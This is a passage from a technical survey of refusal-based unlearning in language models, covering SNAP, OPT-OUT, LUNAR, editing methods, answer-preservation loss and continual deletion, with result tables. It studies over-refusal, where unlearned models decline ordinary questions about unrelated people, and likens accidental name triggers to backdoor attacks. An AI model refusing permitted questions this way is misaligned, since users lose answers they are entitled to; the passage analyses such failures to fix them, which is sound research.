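In the SNAP experiments, instructing a model to decline, without training it to, produced refusals far less often than training did. *OPT-OUT* repeats the comparison with a system prompt telling the model to say it doesn't know if the question is about the target, and otherwise to answer as best it can. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over five real people. Scores run from 0 to 100, and forget quality is Choi and colleagues' own version of the metric, not TOFU's p-value.

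| Method | Forget quality | Retain quality | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 64.8 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning, no retain term | 84.3 | 3.5 | 56.0 |
| DPO with refusals, no retain term | 76.3 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning with retain term | 71.9 | 46.1 | 62.8 |
| DPO with refusals and retain term | 84.9 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

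The instruction did almost no damage and came fairly close to "I don't know" fine-tuning with a retain term. It failed on the smaller Phi-3.5-Mini, where forget quality rose only from 44.9 to 46.6 and retain quality fell from 34.9 to 26.4. A model has to be good at following instructions to apply one like this selectively.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) is more favourable to prompts. It reports that prompts and output filters perform about as well as fine-tuning on three popular benchmarks, including TOFU, though writing a prompt that works can take a lot of effort. It also argues that this exposes weaknesses in the benchmarks, since a prompt doesn't change the weights. Most benchmarks test only outputs, which is reasonable if users can reach the model only through the developer's service. But a prompt or filter gives no protection once someone has a copy of the weights.

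Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, combine the two approaches. They train the model until it has no confident answer to questions about the target, and then trigger the refusal from outside. The trigger is a quantity called free energy,

$$E = -T \log \sum_v e^{z_v / T}$$

where $z_v$ is again the score of token $v$ and $T$ is a constant. It is low when some token has a very high score, as happens when the model has an answer ready. If it exceeds a threshold, the system returns a refusal in place of whatever the model would have written.

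### Templates and preference pairs

Most refusal training uses stock phrases instead of SNAP's tailored replies. Maini and colleagues supplied the list that many later papers copied or adapted, with entries such as "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "That's outside my area of expertise". For each question in the forget set, the developer draws a phrase $r$ at random from the list and minimises

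$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\log p(r \mid x; \theta)$$

averaged over the forget set. The variety keeps the model from clinging to one phrase. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still follows this recipe with a pool of 100 refusals, which it translates for experiments in other languages.

This is ordinary training, so the formulas for gradient ascent apply with their signs reversed. A step of size $\eta$ pushes the scores at each position by

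$$\Delta z_{r} = +\eta\,(1 - p_{r}), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\eta\, p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

where $p_r$ is now the probability of the next token in the refusal. The token that loses most is the most likely one, which at the start of training is usually the beginning of the old answer. The push on the refusal shrinks as the refusal becomes likely, so training settles down instead of running away. The loss contains no separate term for the old answer, which becomes less likely only because the refusal takes its place.

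DPO does have such a term. Write $\Delta_r$ for the change in the refusal's log-probability since the start of training and $\Delta_y$ for the change in the old answer's. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_r - \Delta_y)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

and every training step is scaled by $2\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_r - \Delta_y))$. This factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$ it has fallen to about 0.04 by the time the gap $\Delta_r - \Delta_y$ reaches 40, so DPO has a brake much like NPO's.

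But the loss depends only on the gap. Making the refusal a thousand times more likely lowers the loss as much as making the old answer a thousand times less likely. If the refusal started at one in a trillion, a thousandfold rise takes it to one in a billion, and the model will still almost never write it. A model can therefore reach a low loss while giving neither the old answer nor a refusal. This may partly explain why, in tests by Mekala and colleagues, a model trained with refusal DPO to forget 20 authors gave sensible answers to only 65% of the questions about them.

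The *OPT-OUT* results fit this account. With a retain term, DPO reached a forget quality of 84.9 and "I don't know" fine-tuning reached 71.9. Two of the three measures behind that score use the probabilities of prepared answers, which favors a method that explicitly lowers the old answer's probability. Without a retain term, both methods ruined the model's other answers. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi and colleagues built their new method on NPO instead of refusals. They conceded that it can leave the model producing gibberish and suggested adding "I don't know" training as a simple fix.

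### Why stock phrases strain the model

Mekala and colleagues attribute the instability of refusal DPO to its stock refusal phrases. A stock refusal is the same whatever the question and differs greatly from what the model would have written, so the weights must change more to make it likely.

The push formula makes this plausible. Suppose a model is asked where a certain author was born, and it gives "She" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of its answer and "Unfortunately" a probability of 0.001. Training it on a false answer that begins with "She" pushes that word's score by 0.4 times the step size, compared with 0.999 times the step size for a refusal that begins with "Unfortunately". The rest of the false answer is also mostly text to which the model already gives a high probability, since only the name of the town has to change.

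The evidence is indirect, because Mekala and colleagues compared the models' answers, not how far the weights moved. When they kept the DPO loss but replaced the refusals with plausible false answers, more of the model's answers made sense and model utility rose slightly. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains refusals by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good replies that it produces itself. This required an initial round of ordinary refusal fine-tuning, because without it models refuse so rarely that there would have been nothing to reward.

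Training on a fixed phrase doesn't always do serious harm. *Unlearning That Lasts* trains the model to answer "No idea", using a bounded loss. Forgetting was complete, and "Don't know that" worked equally well. In 4,000 attempts at neighbour questions, the model replied with a refusal, or repeated fragments of one, 4.2% of the time. The test was fairly easy because the questions came from the retain set or were rewordings of questions in it, but the result suggests that the loss matters as much as the phrase.

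Stock phrases also read badly. "I'm drawing a blank on that one" is tolerable once, but a user who asks five questions about Peter Parker will get five such replies and no hint that the name is the problem. These phrases also give the model little help in learning whom the refusals are about. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by putting the name in the refusal. Its 100 templates follow the pattern "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]."

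They tested this on 466 famous people about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions accurately, with a tenth of them to be forgotten. One score measured how much accuracy the model lost on those people, and the other how much it kept on the rest, the retain set. Plain "I don't know" training lowered accuracy more on the people to be forgotten, but it also made the model refuse questions about people in the retain set. On the average of the two scores, the method with names beat the best older method by 5.65 points. It also used extra training questions, made by swapping names between existing ones, but without them it still did about as well as the best older method, or better. The best version kept only 68% of the original accuracy on the retain set.

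"I can't help" is also more honest than "I don't know" if the knowledge is still in the weights. But when the refusal names a person, it reveals even more clearly that they are on a list of people the model is meant to forget.

*RULE* also uses the target's name. Its reward for a question about the target depends partly on whether the reply matches a refusal pattern and partly on whether it mentions the target. An automated judge rated these refusals about twice as helpful as those from plain refusal fine-tuning, and about 1% higher on readability and truthfulness. Since refusal fine-tuning already produces readable text, most of the gain comes from replies that address the question.

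### Steering activations towards a refusal

A chat model can already refuse. When asked how to build a bomb, or what the capital of an invented country is, it will usually decline in its own words and refer to the question. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reuses this ability instead of teaching new phrases. Its goal is *controllability*, which means that the unlearned model says explicitly that it can't answer, in coherent text that fits the context. The researchers contrast this with a model trained by refusal DPO, which answered a clear question about the date of a contract with "I'm not sure what you're asking."

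LUNAR works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. It starts from two sets of prompts. One is the forget set $D_F$, and the other is a reference set $D_{\text{ref}}$ of prompts that the model already declines. These are either harmful requests or 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. The *unlearning vector* at a given layer is the difference between the average activations $a(x)$ for the two sets:

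$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{x \in D_F} a(x)$$

Training then moves the activation for each question in the forget set from $a(x)$ to $a(x) + v$, and keeps the activations for the retain set where they were. On average, the activations for questions about the target end up where those for the declined prompts are. But the same $v$ is added to each one, so the differences between them remain, which is probably why the refusals can still mention what the user asked. When asked about the contract, LUNAR's model replied that it could not determine the effective date, and named both companies.

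Training changes only one matrix, the *down-projection* of a single layer, which writes that layer's results back into the stream of activations. This step is linear, so finding the new matrix is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Shen and colleagues use gradient descent instead, because the exact solution requires inverting a very large matrix.

Choosing the layer involves trying several and comparing the resulting replies with two lists of sentences. A good layer produces replies that resemble sentences such as "I don't have access to this information" and don't resemble sentences about danger or ethics. Without the second condition, steering towards harmful requests could make the model treat a question about Peter Parker as immoral.

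They tested the method on TOFU and on PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented contracts between invented parties. Their *deviation score* combines the word overlap with the old answers on the forget set, $R_F$, and with the correct answers on the retain set, $R_R$:

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{R_F^2 + (1 - R_R)^2}$$

Low is good. An overlap of 0.05 on forgotten contracts and 0.94 on retained ones would give 7.8. *Refusal quality* is the similarity in meaning between the model's replies and a set of desirable refusals, so high is good. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

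| Model | Deviation, PISTOL | Refusal quality, PISTOL | Deviation, TOFU | Refusal quality, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 34.1 | 0.355 | 31.7 | 0.429 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 0.353 | 40.7 | 0.456 |
| NPO | 39.8 | 0.352 | 33.4 | 0.509 |
| DPO with refusals | 22.8 | 0.524 | 15.2 | 0.515 |
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 0.677 | 14.9 | 0.608 |

LUNAR is clearly ahead on PISTOL's contracts, where its deviation was about a quarter to a third of refusal DPO's across three models. Shen and colleagues report improvements of up to 11.7 times, but that figure compares LUNAR with the weakest method, on Gemma. On TOFU, LUNAR and DPO were practically level for Llama 2, but DPO did much worse on Qwen2, with a deviation of 60.7 against LUNAR's 14.3. Shen and colleagues point out that LUNAR's replies on TOFU are better than its score suggests, because refusals that repeat parts of the question also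 share words with TOFU's long answers.

The refusal quality score somewhat favours LUNAR, because LUNAR picks its layer using nearly the same measure. Neither score uses the retrained model as the ideal. That model invents contract dates, which lowers its result on both scores.

LUNAR also removed facts that Llama 2 had learned in its original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Overlap with the old answers fell to zero, while overlap on retained facts was 0.98. Both reference sets worked for these facts, but harmful requests worked better for facts learned in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to admit that it doesn't know something. When unlearning requests arrived one after another, results stayed close to those for a single request, while the older methods became brittle. LUNAR needs a model that can already refuse, either through safety training or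 by recognising nonsense.

In a later paper, *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) question the choice of a single layer. They took activations from a model trained on ten TOFU authors and transplanted them, one at a time, into a model that had not been trained on those authors. The second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly by itself and all of them with the transplant. This means the answer is already present at some middle layer, and the later layers only read it out. That layer varies widely between questions, so one fixed layer cannot suit them all.

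In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, LUNAR's forget quality on TOFU fell from 0.62 to 0.16 as the number of authors to forget rose from two to twenty, while the score of a method that chooses the layer separately for each question fell from 0.97 to 0.72. LUNAR's score for ten authors was 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.41 over three runs, so its success depends a good deal on luck. Forget quality doesn't measure whether the model refused politely, though.

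### Editing a fact into a refusal

*Knowledge editing* is a separate line of research that changes single facts in a model, usually to correct or update them. An editor might replace the name of a former president with that of the new one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, noticed that the new "fact" could just as well be a refusal, and tried five existing editors:

- **ROME** treats one part of the network as a table of keys and values, finds where it stores the fact, and alters the weights there.
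- **MEMIT** extends ROME to many facts at once.
- **AlphaEdit** improves on MEMIT by restricting each change to directions in the weights that should leave other knowledge alone.
- **GRACE** leaves the weights as they are and looks up edited answers in an added codebook.
- **WISE** keeps edits in a separate side memory.

They compared the editing methods with older unlearning methods on two kinds of knowledge. The model had learned general facts, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, in its original training, and had to forget 40 of them. It had learned the PISTOL contracts in fine-tuning, and had to forget the answers to 20 questions about them. Each cell below gives the word overlap with the old answers on the forget set, which should be low, followed by the overlap on the retain set, which should be high.

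| Method | Llama 2, general facts | Mistral, general facts | Llama 2, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 |

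AlphaEdit and WISE did best on general facts in Llama 2. GRACE made the model forget little or nothing, and ROME and MEMIT wrecked it. In Li and colleagues' own results, neither AlphaEdit nor WISE performed consistently well in every setting, although they conclude that both did. WISE left Mistral with an overlap of 0.13 on the facts it should have kept. AlphaEdit did similar damage on the contracts, where DPO was much better. Even on Mistral's general facts, gradient ascent with a retain term balanced forgetting and retention better than either editor, although it had the advantage of training on the retain set, which the editors did not use.

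The narrower claim, that editing suits knowledge from the original training better than knowledge from fine-tuning, holds for Llama 2. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store the two kinds of knowledge differently, and that inventors designed these editors for knowledge from the original training. Requests to forget a real person also mostly concern that kind.

ROME and MEMIT fail because the weight changes from each edit accumulate. In unlearning, unlike ordinary editing, many questions can share one refusal, so Li and colleagues joined the questions in groups of five and edited each group as if it were a single question. This reduced 80 edits to 16. On a score that adds retained overlap to forgotten overlap, where the maximum is 2 and a useless model gets 1, ROME rose to 1.62 and MEMIT to 1.63. AlphaEdit scored 1.64 and refusal DPO 1.12.

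Stock phrases also caused trouble for the model-editing methods. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a model that AlphaEdit had edited to say "I don't know" answered "204 years ago." Li and colleagues then had the model write its own refusal for each question before the edit, much as GPT-3.5 does in SNAP. With both AlphaEdit and WISE, the edited model began to decline in sentences that named the novel. Twenty volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5. With tailored refusals, WISE's score for trustworthiness fell slightly to 2.93, while its score for how well the reply fitted the question rose to 3.21. AlphaEdit improved on both but reached only 2.01 and 2.12, below refusal DPO, even though it removed the facts better than WISE.

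## Why refusals spread to questions the model should answer

SNAP's models refused 20% to 30% of questions that had nothing to do with Marvel. Other kinds of refusal training can even leave a model refusing almost everything.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the spread of refusals to the similarity between questions. Refusal training makes "I don't know" more likely after each question in the forget set. "Who is Peter Parker's aunt?" and "How are Gamora and Nebula related?" are both short questions about a fictional character's family, and the model processes them in much the same way. A weight change that makes a refusal more likely after the first question will tend to do the same for the second. Nothing in the forget set shows that refusals should depend on the name rather than the form of the question.

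### What the usual retain terms leave out

The retain term should prevent this, but the usual versions protect the probability of the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues point out that refusal training barely lowers that probability. They compared methods for forgetting ten TOFU authors, using the ordinary retain term. After NPO, the probability of correct answers about the other authors fell to 0.32, but the replies still contained about half of the correct wording. After "I don't know" fine-tuning, the probability was 0.74, but the word overlap with the correct answers was only 0.01 because the model refused nearly every question.

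A model can score 0.74 and still almost never give the correct answer, because the score averages the model's probability for each word of that answer when the evaluator supplies the correct words before it. Refusal training probably reduces the first word's probability the most. If the first word of a ten-word answer has a probability of 0.01 and the other nine have 0.9 each, the average is 0.81, yet the model will begin its reply with that first word only once in a hundred attempts.

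An ordinary retain term opposes refusals, but only weakly while they are unlikely. Raising the probability of the correct answer's first word also lowers the scores of the alternatives, including "Sorry", in proportion to the probability each already has. When "Sorry" has a probability of 0.001, the retain term lowers its score by a thousandth of the step size, while the forget set raises it by nearly a full step. The retain term also covers only the text of the correct answer, so it doesn't train what the model writes after "Sorry". The KL-divergence version has the same gap because it also compares the two models only along the correct answer.

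The spread depends on how much the model has to forget. With two authors in the forget set, "I don't know" fine-tuning left a word overlap of 0.47 on the other fictitious authors and 0.87 on world facts. With ten, both scores were close to zero, and the model no longer answered even questions such as where the Eiffel Tower is. After unlearning twenty, the model replied "That's a mystery to me as well" when a user asked for the romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, who was not one of the twenty.

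### Twenty real people

Yuan and colleagues saw the same thing with real people when they also tested refusal training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in the 20-person experiment where maximum entropy did so well. The first three columns of scores are for similar people whom the training left out.

| Model | Probability of correct answers | Word overlap | Utility on similar people | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA |
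|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning, ordinary retain term | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| DPO with refusals, ordinary retain term | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| DPO with refusals, KL retain term | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning, answer-preservation loss | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

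Utility is again a harmonic mean, here of six measures, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. After "I don't know" fine-tuning, the entailment score was zero because none of the replies implied the correct answer. An ordinary average would have been 0.31, down from 0.70. It would have been that high partly because the refusals repeat no words, which gave them a perfect score for token entropy. The utility score of zero is still fair, because a word overlap of 0.0015 means that the model was refusing practically every question about people it should have known.

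The second row is good evidence for the explanation above, since the correct answers kept all their probability and the model still didn't give them. DPO fits the explanation less well because it lowered that probability by more than a third, as expected from a loss that explicitly suppresses the old answers.

Tests of general ability showed little sign of the problem. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell only from 0.64 to 0.62 under all three methods. Such a test can miss the problem because a model that has to choose between given answers can't refuse. The format is only part of the explanation, since GSM8K requires written answers to arithmetic problems and its scores also fell only slightly, from 0.76 to between 0.72 and 0.75. TriviaQA's questions are much closer than GSM8K's to questions about a person's life. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites earlier evidence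 that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU can miss the collateral damage of unlearning.

Refusal training can also badly damage answers to neighbour questions while leaving trivia mostly intact. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After "I don't know" fine-tuning, the TriviaQA score was 0.46, not far below the original 0.51, but utility on similar people was still 0.00. With refusal DPO, LoRA improved neither score much.

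*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder problem on RWKU, a benchmark built around 200 public figures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on facts it should have kept fell from 92% to 74% after refusal fine-tuning and to 69% after refusal DPO. The problem may be milder partly because the models had forgotten less, since they still got 52% and 45% of the forget-set questions right.

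To allow for such differences, Ye and colleagues divide the accuracy lost on the retain set by the accuracy lost on the forget set:

| Method | Retain cost, Llama 3 | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.54 | 0.58 |

By this measure, refusal training harmed retained knowledge clearly more than suppression did on Llama, and about the same or slightly more on Mistral. The losses were mainly in facts tested in question-and-answer form, which Ye and colleagues attribute to over-refusal.

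Over-refusal can look like an improvement. On HaluEval, a test of how prone a model is to making false statements, refusal DPO raised Llama's score from 0.71 to 0.92. Ye and colleagues suspect the test's criteria happen to favour a model that declines to answer. Mistral's score, however, fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

### A loss that pushes the refusal down

The last row of the 20-person table used a different retain term, which Yuan and colleagues call the *answer-preservation loss*. For each retain question $x$ with its correct answer $y$, it draws a stock refusal $r$ at random and compares the two:

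$$L_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(r \mid x; \theta)}{p(y \mid x; \theta)}\right)$$

averaged over the retain set, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. The loss is low when the correct answer is much likelier than the refusal. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{AP}} = W \,\nabla_\theta \big(\log p(r \mid x; \theta) - \log p(y \mid x; \theta)\big), \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{p(y \mid x; \theta)}{p(r \mid x; \theta)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

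Training moves the weights against the gradient, so each step makes the refusal less likely and the correct answer more likely. The weight $W$ sets how hard it pushes, and it grows as the refusal catches up:

| State of the model on a retain question | $W$ with $\beta = 1$ | $W$ with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer 500 times likelier than the refusal | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| Both equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
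| Refusal 10 times likelier than the correct answer | 0.91 | 0.56 |

With $\beta = 1$, the loss has little effect while the correct answer is much likelier than a refusal, and a strong effect once the refusal becomes nearly as likely. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the weight $W$ much less sensitive to the ratio of the two probabilities. These are probabilities of whole sentences, so a memorised answer could easily be a trillion times likelier than a stock phrase. At that ratio, $W$ is practically zero with $\beta = 1$ and about 0.06 with $\beta = 0.1$. Using $\beta = 0.1$ therefore gives the retain questions some protection from the start, while a refusal is still far less likely than the correct answer.

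The answer preservation loss, like DPO's, depends only on the ratio between two probabilities, so a model can reduce it by making refusals less likely without making correct answers more likely. That seems to have happened with the 20 people. With answer preservation, the correct answers had a probability of 0.30 and word overlap was 0.71. With the ordinary retain term, their probability was 0.36, but word overlap was almost zero.

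With answer preservation, the TriviaQA score still dropped by a third. The score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 0.36 to 0.27, lower than under any of the three ordinary refusal methods. On TOFU, answer preservation also weakened forgetting somewhat. With ten authors to forget, forget efficacy was 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary retain term, but utility rose from zero to 0.75. Adding the answer-preservation loss to refusal DPO also restored utility, but lowered forget efficacy from 0.82 to 0.55.

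The main result held up when another group tested it. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on TOFU on a scale from 0 to 100. With answer preservation, utility was between 74 and 76 whether the model had to forget two, ten or twenty authors. With the usual retain terms, the utility of "I don't know" fine-tuning fell to 0 for ten authors and to between 5 and 8 for twenty, and refusal DPO scored 0 on both. The group also found that answer preservation was weaker at forgetting. Their own method, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with blurred attention rather than to refuse, had about the same utility as answer preservation on the two larger tasks and a forgetting score of 78, compared with 61 for answer preservation.

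Later methods build the same idea into other kinds of training. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning with a reward for each word. On forget-set questions, the model gains a point for words typical of refusals and loses one for words that give away the fact, such as the title of a novel. On retain questions they reverse both signs, so the model directly loses points for refusing. They also find that performance drops most on the retain questions closest to the forget set, and they sample those questions more often.

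*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that handle images as well as text. It defines success partly as a refusal rate near 1 on the forget set and near 0 on the retain set. The method trains the model on replies it has just written. For a retain question, a frozen copy of the original model gets the correct answer in its prompt and supplies the probabilities that the trained model should match at each word of the reply. If the reply starts to become a refusal, the training covers that refusal, which an ordinary retain term would leave out.

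After forgetting 5% of a set of invented people, the smaller of Chen and colleagues' two Qwen models scored 0.58 on written answers about the rest, up from 0.55, and 0.42 on real celebrities, up from 0.40. It could hardly have scored this well if it had routinely refused such questions. However, the training used more retain examples than forget examples, and Chen and colleagues credit this balance with preventing a general tendency to refuse.

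### When requests keep arriving

A company that honours deletion requests will have to repeat the training, and each round can add to the damage. Yuan and colleagues tested this by making a model forget two, ten or twenty TOFU authors at a time, over up to ten rounds. In each round, the retain set contained all the authors the model had not yet had to forget.

Refusal DPO reduced utility to nearly zero at some point even in the series that unlearned two authors per round. Utility did not collapse in that series under "I don't know" fine-tuning with the ordinary retain term. Answer preservation also kept utility high there, but in the series with larger rounds utility declined towards the end and was close to zero once 90% of the authors had been unlearned.

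In the late decline, the model lost general knowledge about real authors and the world but still answered questions about the remaining fictitious authors well, so the original problem had not returned. Yuan and colleagues guess that with fewer retain questions left, training quickly makes the correct answers to them far more likely than any refusal, so $W$ shrinks and the protection fades. A simpler reason may be that a few hundred questions about fictitious authors don't represent general knowledge very well.

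Their fix is consistent with either explanation. They topped up the retain set with random examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so that it never fell below 2,000 examples. By the last round, only 400 questions about fictitious authors remained, and four-fifths of the retain set came from Alpaca. Adding the Alpaca examples largely prevented the decline, even though they had nothing to do with TOFU. It is still unclear how best to choose the extra data when a developer has much more to forget than to retain.

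NPO and refusal DPO have a further difficulty with a series of unlearning requests, because they normally measure change against the model left by the previous round. Yuan and colleagues found that utility stabilised when NPO always used the original model as its reference, but they did not try this with refusal DPO. A company that keeps the original model also keeps the data it promised to erase. The answer-preservation loss needs no reference model.

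Unlearning requests handled in series do more damage than their number alone would explain. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares a series of requests with the same requests each applied to a fresh copy of the model. At the same level of forgetting, each request in the series reduced the model's utility more, and the gap widened as the series went on. The paper calls this *cascading degradation* and proves, under its assumptions, that an earlier request makes the weights change more during a later, related one. Real requests are often similar to one another, as requests to forget the names of private individuals would be.

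*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* tries to keep the rounds from interfering. In a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_\ell$, a change $\Delta W_\ell$ makes no difference to the output for $x$ if $\Delta W_\ell\, x = 0$. After each round, the method stores the main directions of the layer's inputs for the questions just forgotten. In later rounds it removes those directions from every update:

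$$\tilde G = G\,(I - P)$$

Here $G$ is the gradient for the layer, $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ projects onto the stored directions. If Peter Parker was the first request and Black Panther the second, training on Black Panther leaves how the model handles questions about Peter Parker roughly unchanged. The projection also applies to the retain term, so retain training can't bring back the forgotten answers.

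This limits one source of damage, because later rounds no longer push the model along directions where it has already forgotten enough. But the method stores directions from forget sets only, so within each round the neighbour questions still depend on the retain term for protection. Reworded questions about an earlier target may also fall outside the stored directions, and each round leaves fewer directions available for the next.

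### The target's name as a trigger

An unlearned model can also wrongly refuse a question about a different subject because it contains words from the forget set. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about Spider-Man might refuse to answer a user who writes, "I named my dog Peter Parker. How often should I feed him?"

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearning to a *backdoor attack*, in which someone plants training examples that teach a model to misbehave whenever it reads a certain trigger word. Unlearning does something similar by accident. Training on the forget set repeatedly pairs the target's name with a disturbed internal state or an unusual answer, so the model learns to respond that way wherever the name occurs.

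Their test used hazardous knowledge instead of people. They made the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr unlearn material on biology and hacking, then took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The equivalent for Peter Parker would be to ask for the capital of France and offer Paris, Rome, Madrid and Peter Parker. The change should make a question slightly easier, and it did for the original model. The results for refusal DPO, in per cent correct, were very different:

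| Model | Hazardous knowledge (low is good) | MMLU | MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| DPO, squared-error retain term | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 |
| The same, with random noise | 29.2 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| DPO, KL retain term | 27.1 | 53.7 | 40.8 |
| The same, with random noise | 28.2 | 54.5 | 47.1 |

With the squared-error retain term, which penalises differences from the original model's log-probabilities, adding one irrelevant term to the questions lowered the model's score to that of random guessing among four options. This drop did not appear on the unaltered test. NPO's score also fell, to 29.4 with a KL retain term, so the problem isn't limited to refusal training.

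The rows with noise show the remedy, *random noise augmentation*. It changes only the retain term:

1. Run each retain example through a frozen copy of the original model.
2. At one chosen layer, add a small amount of random Gaussian noise to the activations.
3. Let the rest of the frozen copy finish the computation, and train the unlearned model to match the slightly noisy result.

Training on slightly varied targets is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those caused by words from the forget set. The method needs no extra passes through the model. It recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy with the squared-error retain term, but only a third with the KL one. More familiar ways to prevent overfitting were less reliable. Dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, lowered the KL model's score on the altered questions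 from 40.8 to 27.9.

Dang and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee, though a modest one. If the word from the forget set disturbs the activations with variance $\eta$ and the training noise has variance $\nu$, then the probability that the noise-trained model resists the disturbance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+k}\right)$$

where $k$ is the ratio of the model's sensitivity with the word present to its sensitivity without it. With equal variances and $k = 1$, this gives 0.35. Stronger training noise raises the figure, but never above 0.5. In practice, accuracy on the altered questions rose with the noise up to a point and then fell again.

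Refusal DPO lowered scores on most other tests by about two points or less. But these results are only indirect evidence about the dog called Peter Parker. The altered questions contained a virus's name and were multiple choice, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model would refuse an open question about a pet. Accidental triggers could also be more common with a person's name, because many other people share the same first name or surname.

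Noise augmentation makes the model's other answers more reliable but doesn't remove any more of the target knowledge. Dang and colleagues say that this kind of unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Their noise-trained models relearned the hazardous material from a few forget-set examples faster than the models trained without noise.

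## When a refusal hides the knowledge or fails at the next question

Suppose two models both reply "I don't know" when a user asks the name of Peter Parker's aunt. One no longer connects any name with the question, but the other would still pick "May" from a list of five names. A user who asks only once can't tell the two models apart, and both get the same score on a test that only checks whether the old answer appears in the reply.

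Refusal training is likely to produce a model that can still pick "May" from a list, because its loss rewards the model for starting its reply with a refusal and does not cover choosing between options. The SNAP paper acknowledged from the start that the knowledge stays in the weights.

### Honest unlearning and how to measure it

Gu and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call honest unlearning. The model must stay as capable and truthful as before on everything it should retain. It must also have actually lost the forgotten knowledge, admit this when asked, and stick to that answer when the question is repeated or rephrased. A reply is dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the forgotten facts, invents a substitute, even a plausible one, or refuses once and then answers. The demand for consistency applies only to factual or high-risk questions, because varied answers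 are acceptable in tasks such as writing poems.

They tested nine methods on hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark, mostly with the Zephyr model. One was "I don't know" fine-tuning with the answer-preservation loss, and five were variants of gradient ascent and NPO. The other three, maximum entropy, RMU and BLUR, are meant to scramble what the model computes about the target. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random direction, and BLUR is a version of RMU designed to do less damage elsewhere.

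Their main measurements on the forgotten material were:

- **Accuracy** on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The evaluator takes whichever option the model finds most probable, so the model has no way to refuse.
- **Rejection rate**, the share of about 1,200 open questions that the model declines or answers with an admission of uncertainty. A pattern-matching program finds the refusals. When GPT-4.1-mini checked 4,000 replies, it agreed with 88% of the program's detections and found that the program had caught 91% of all refusals.
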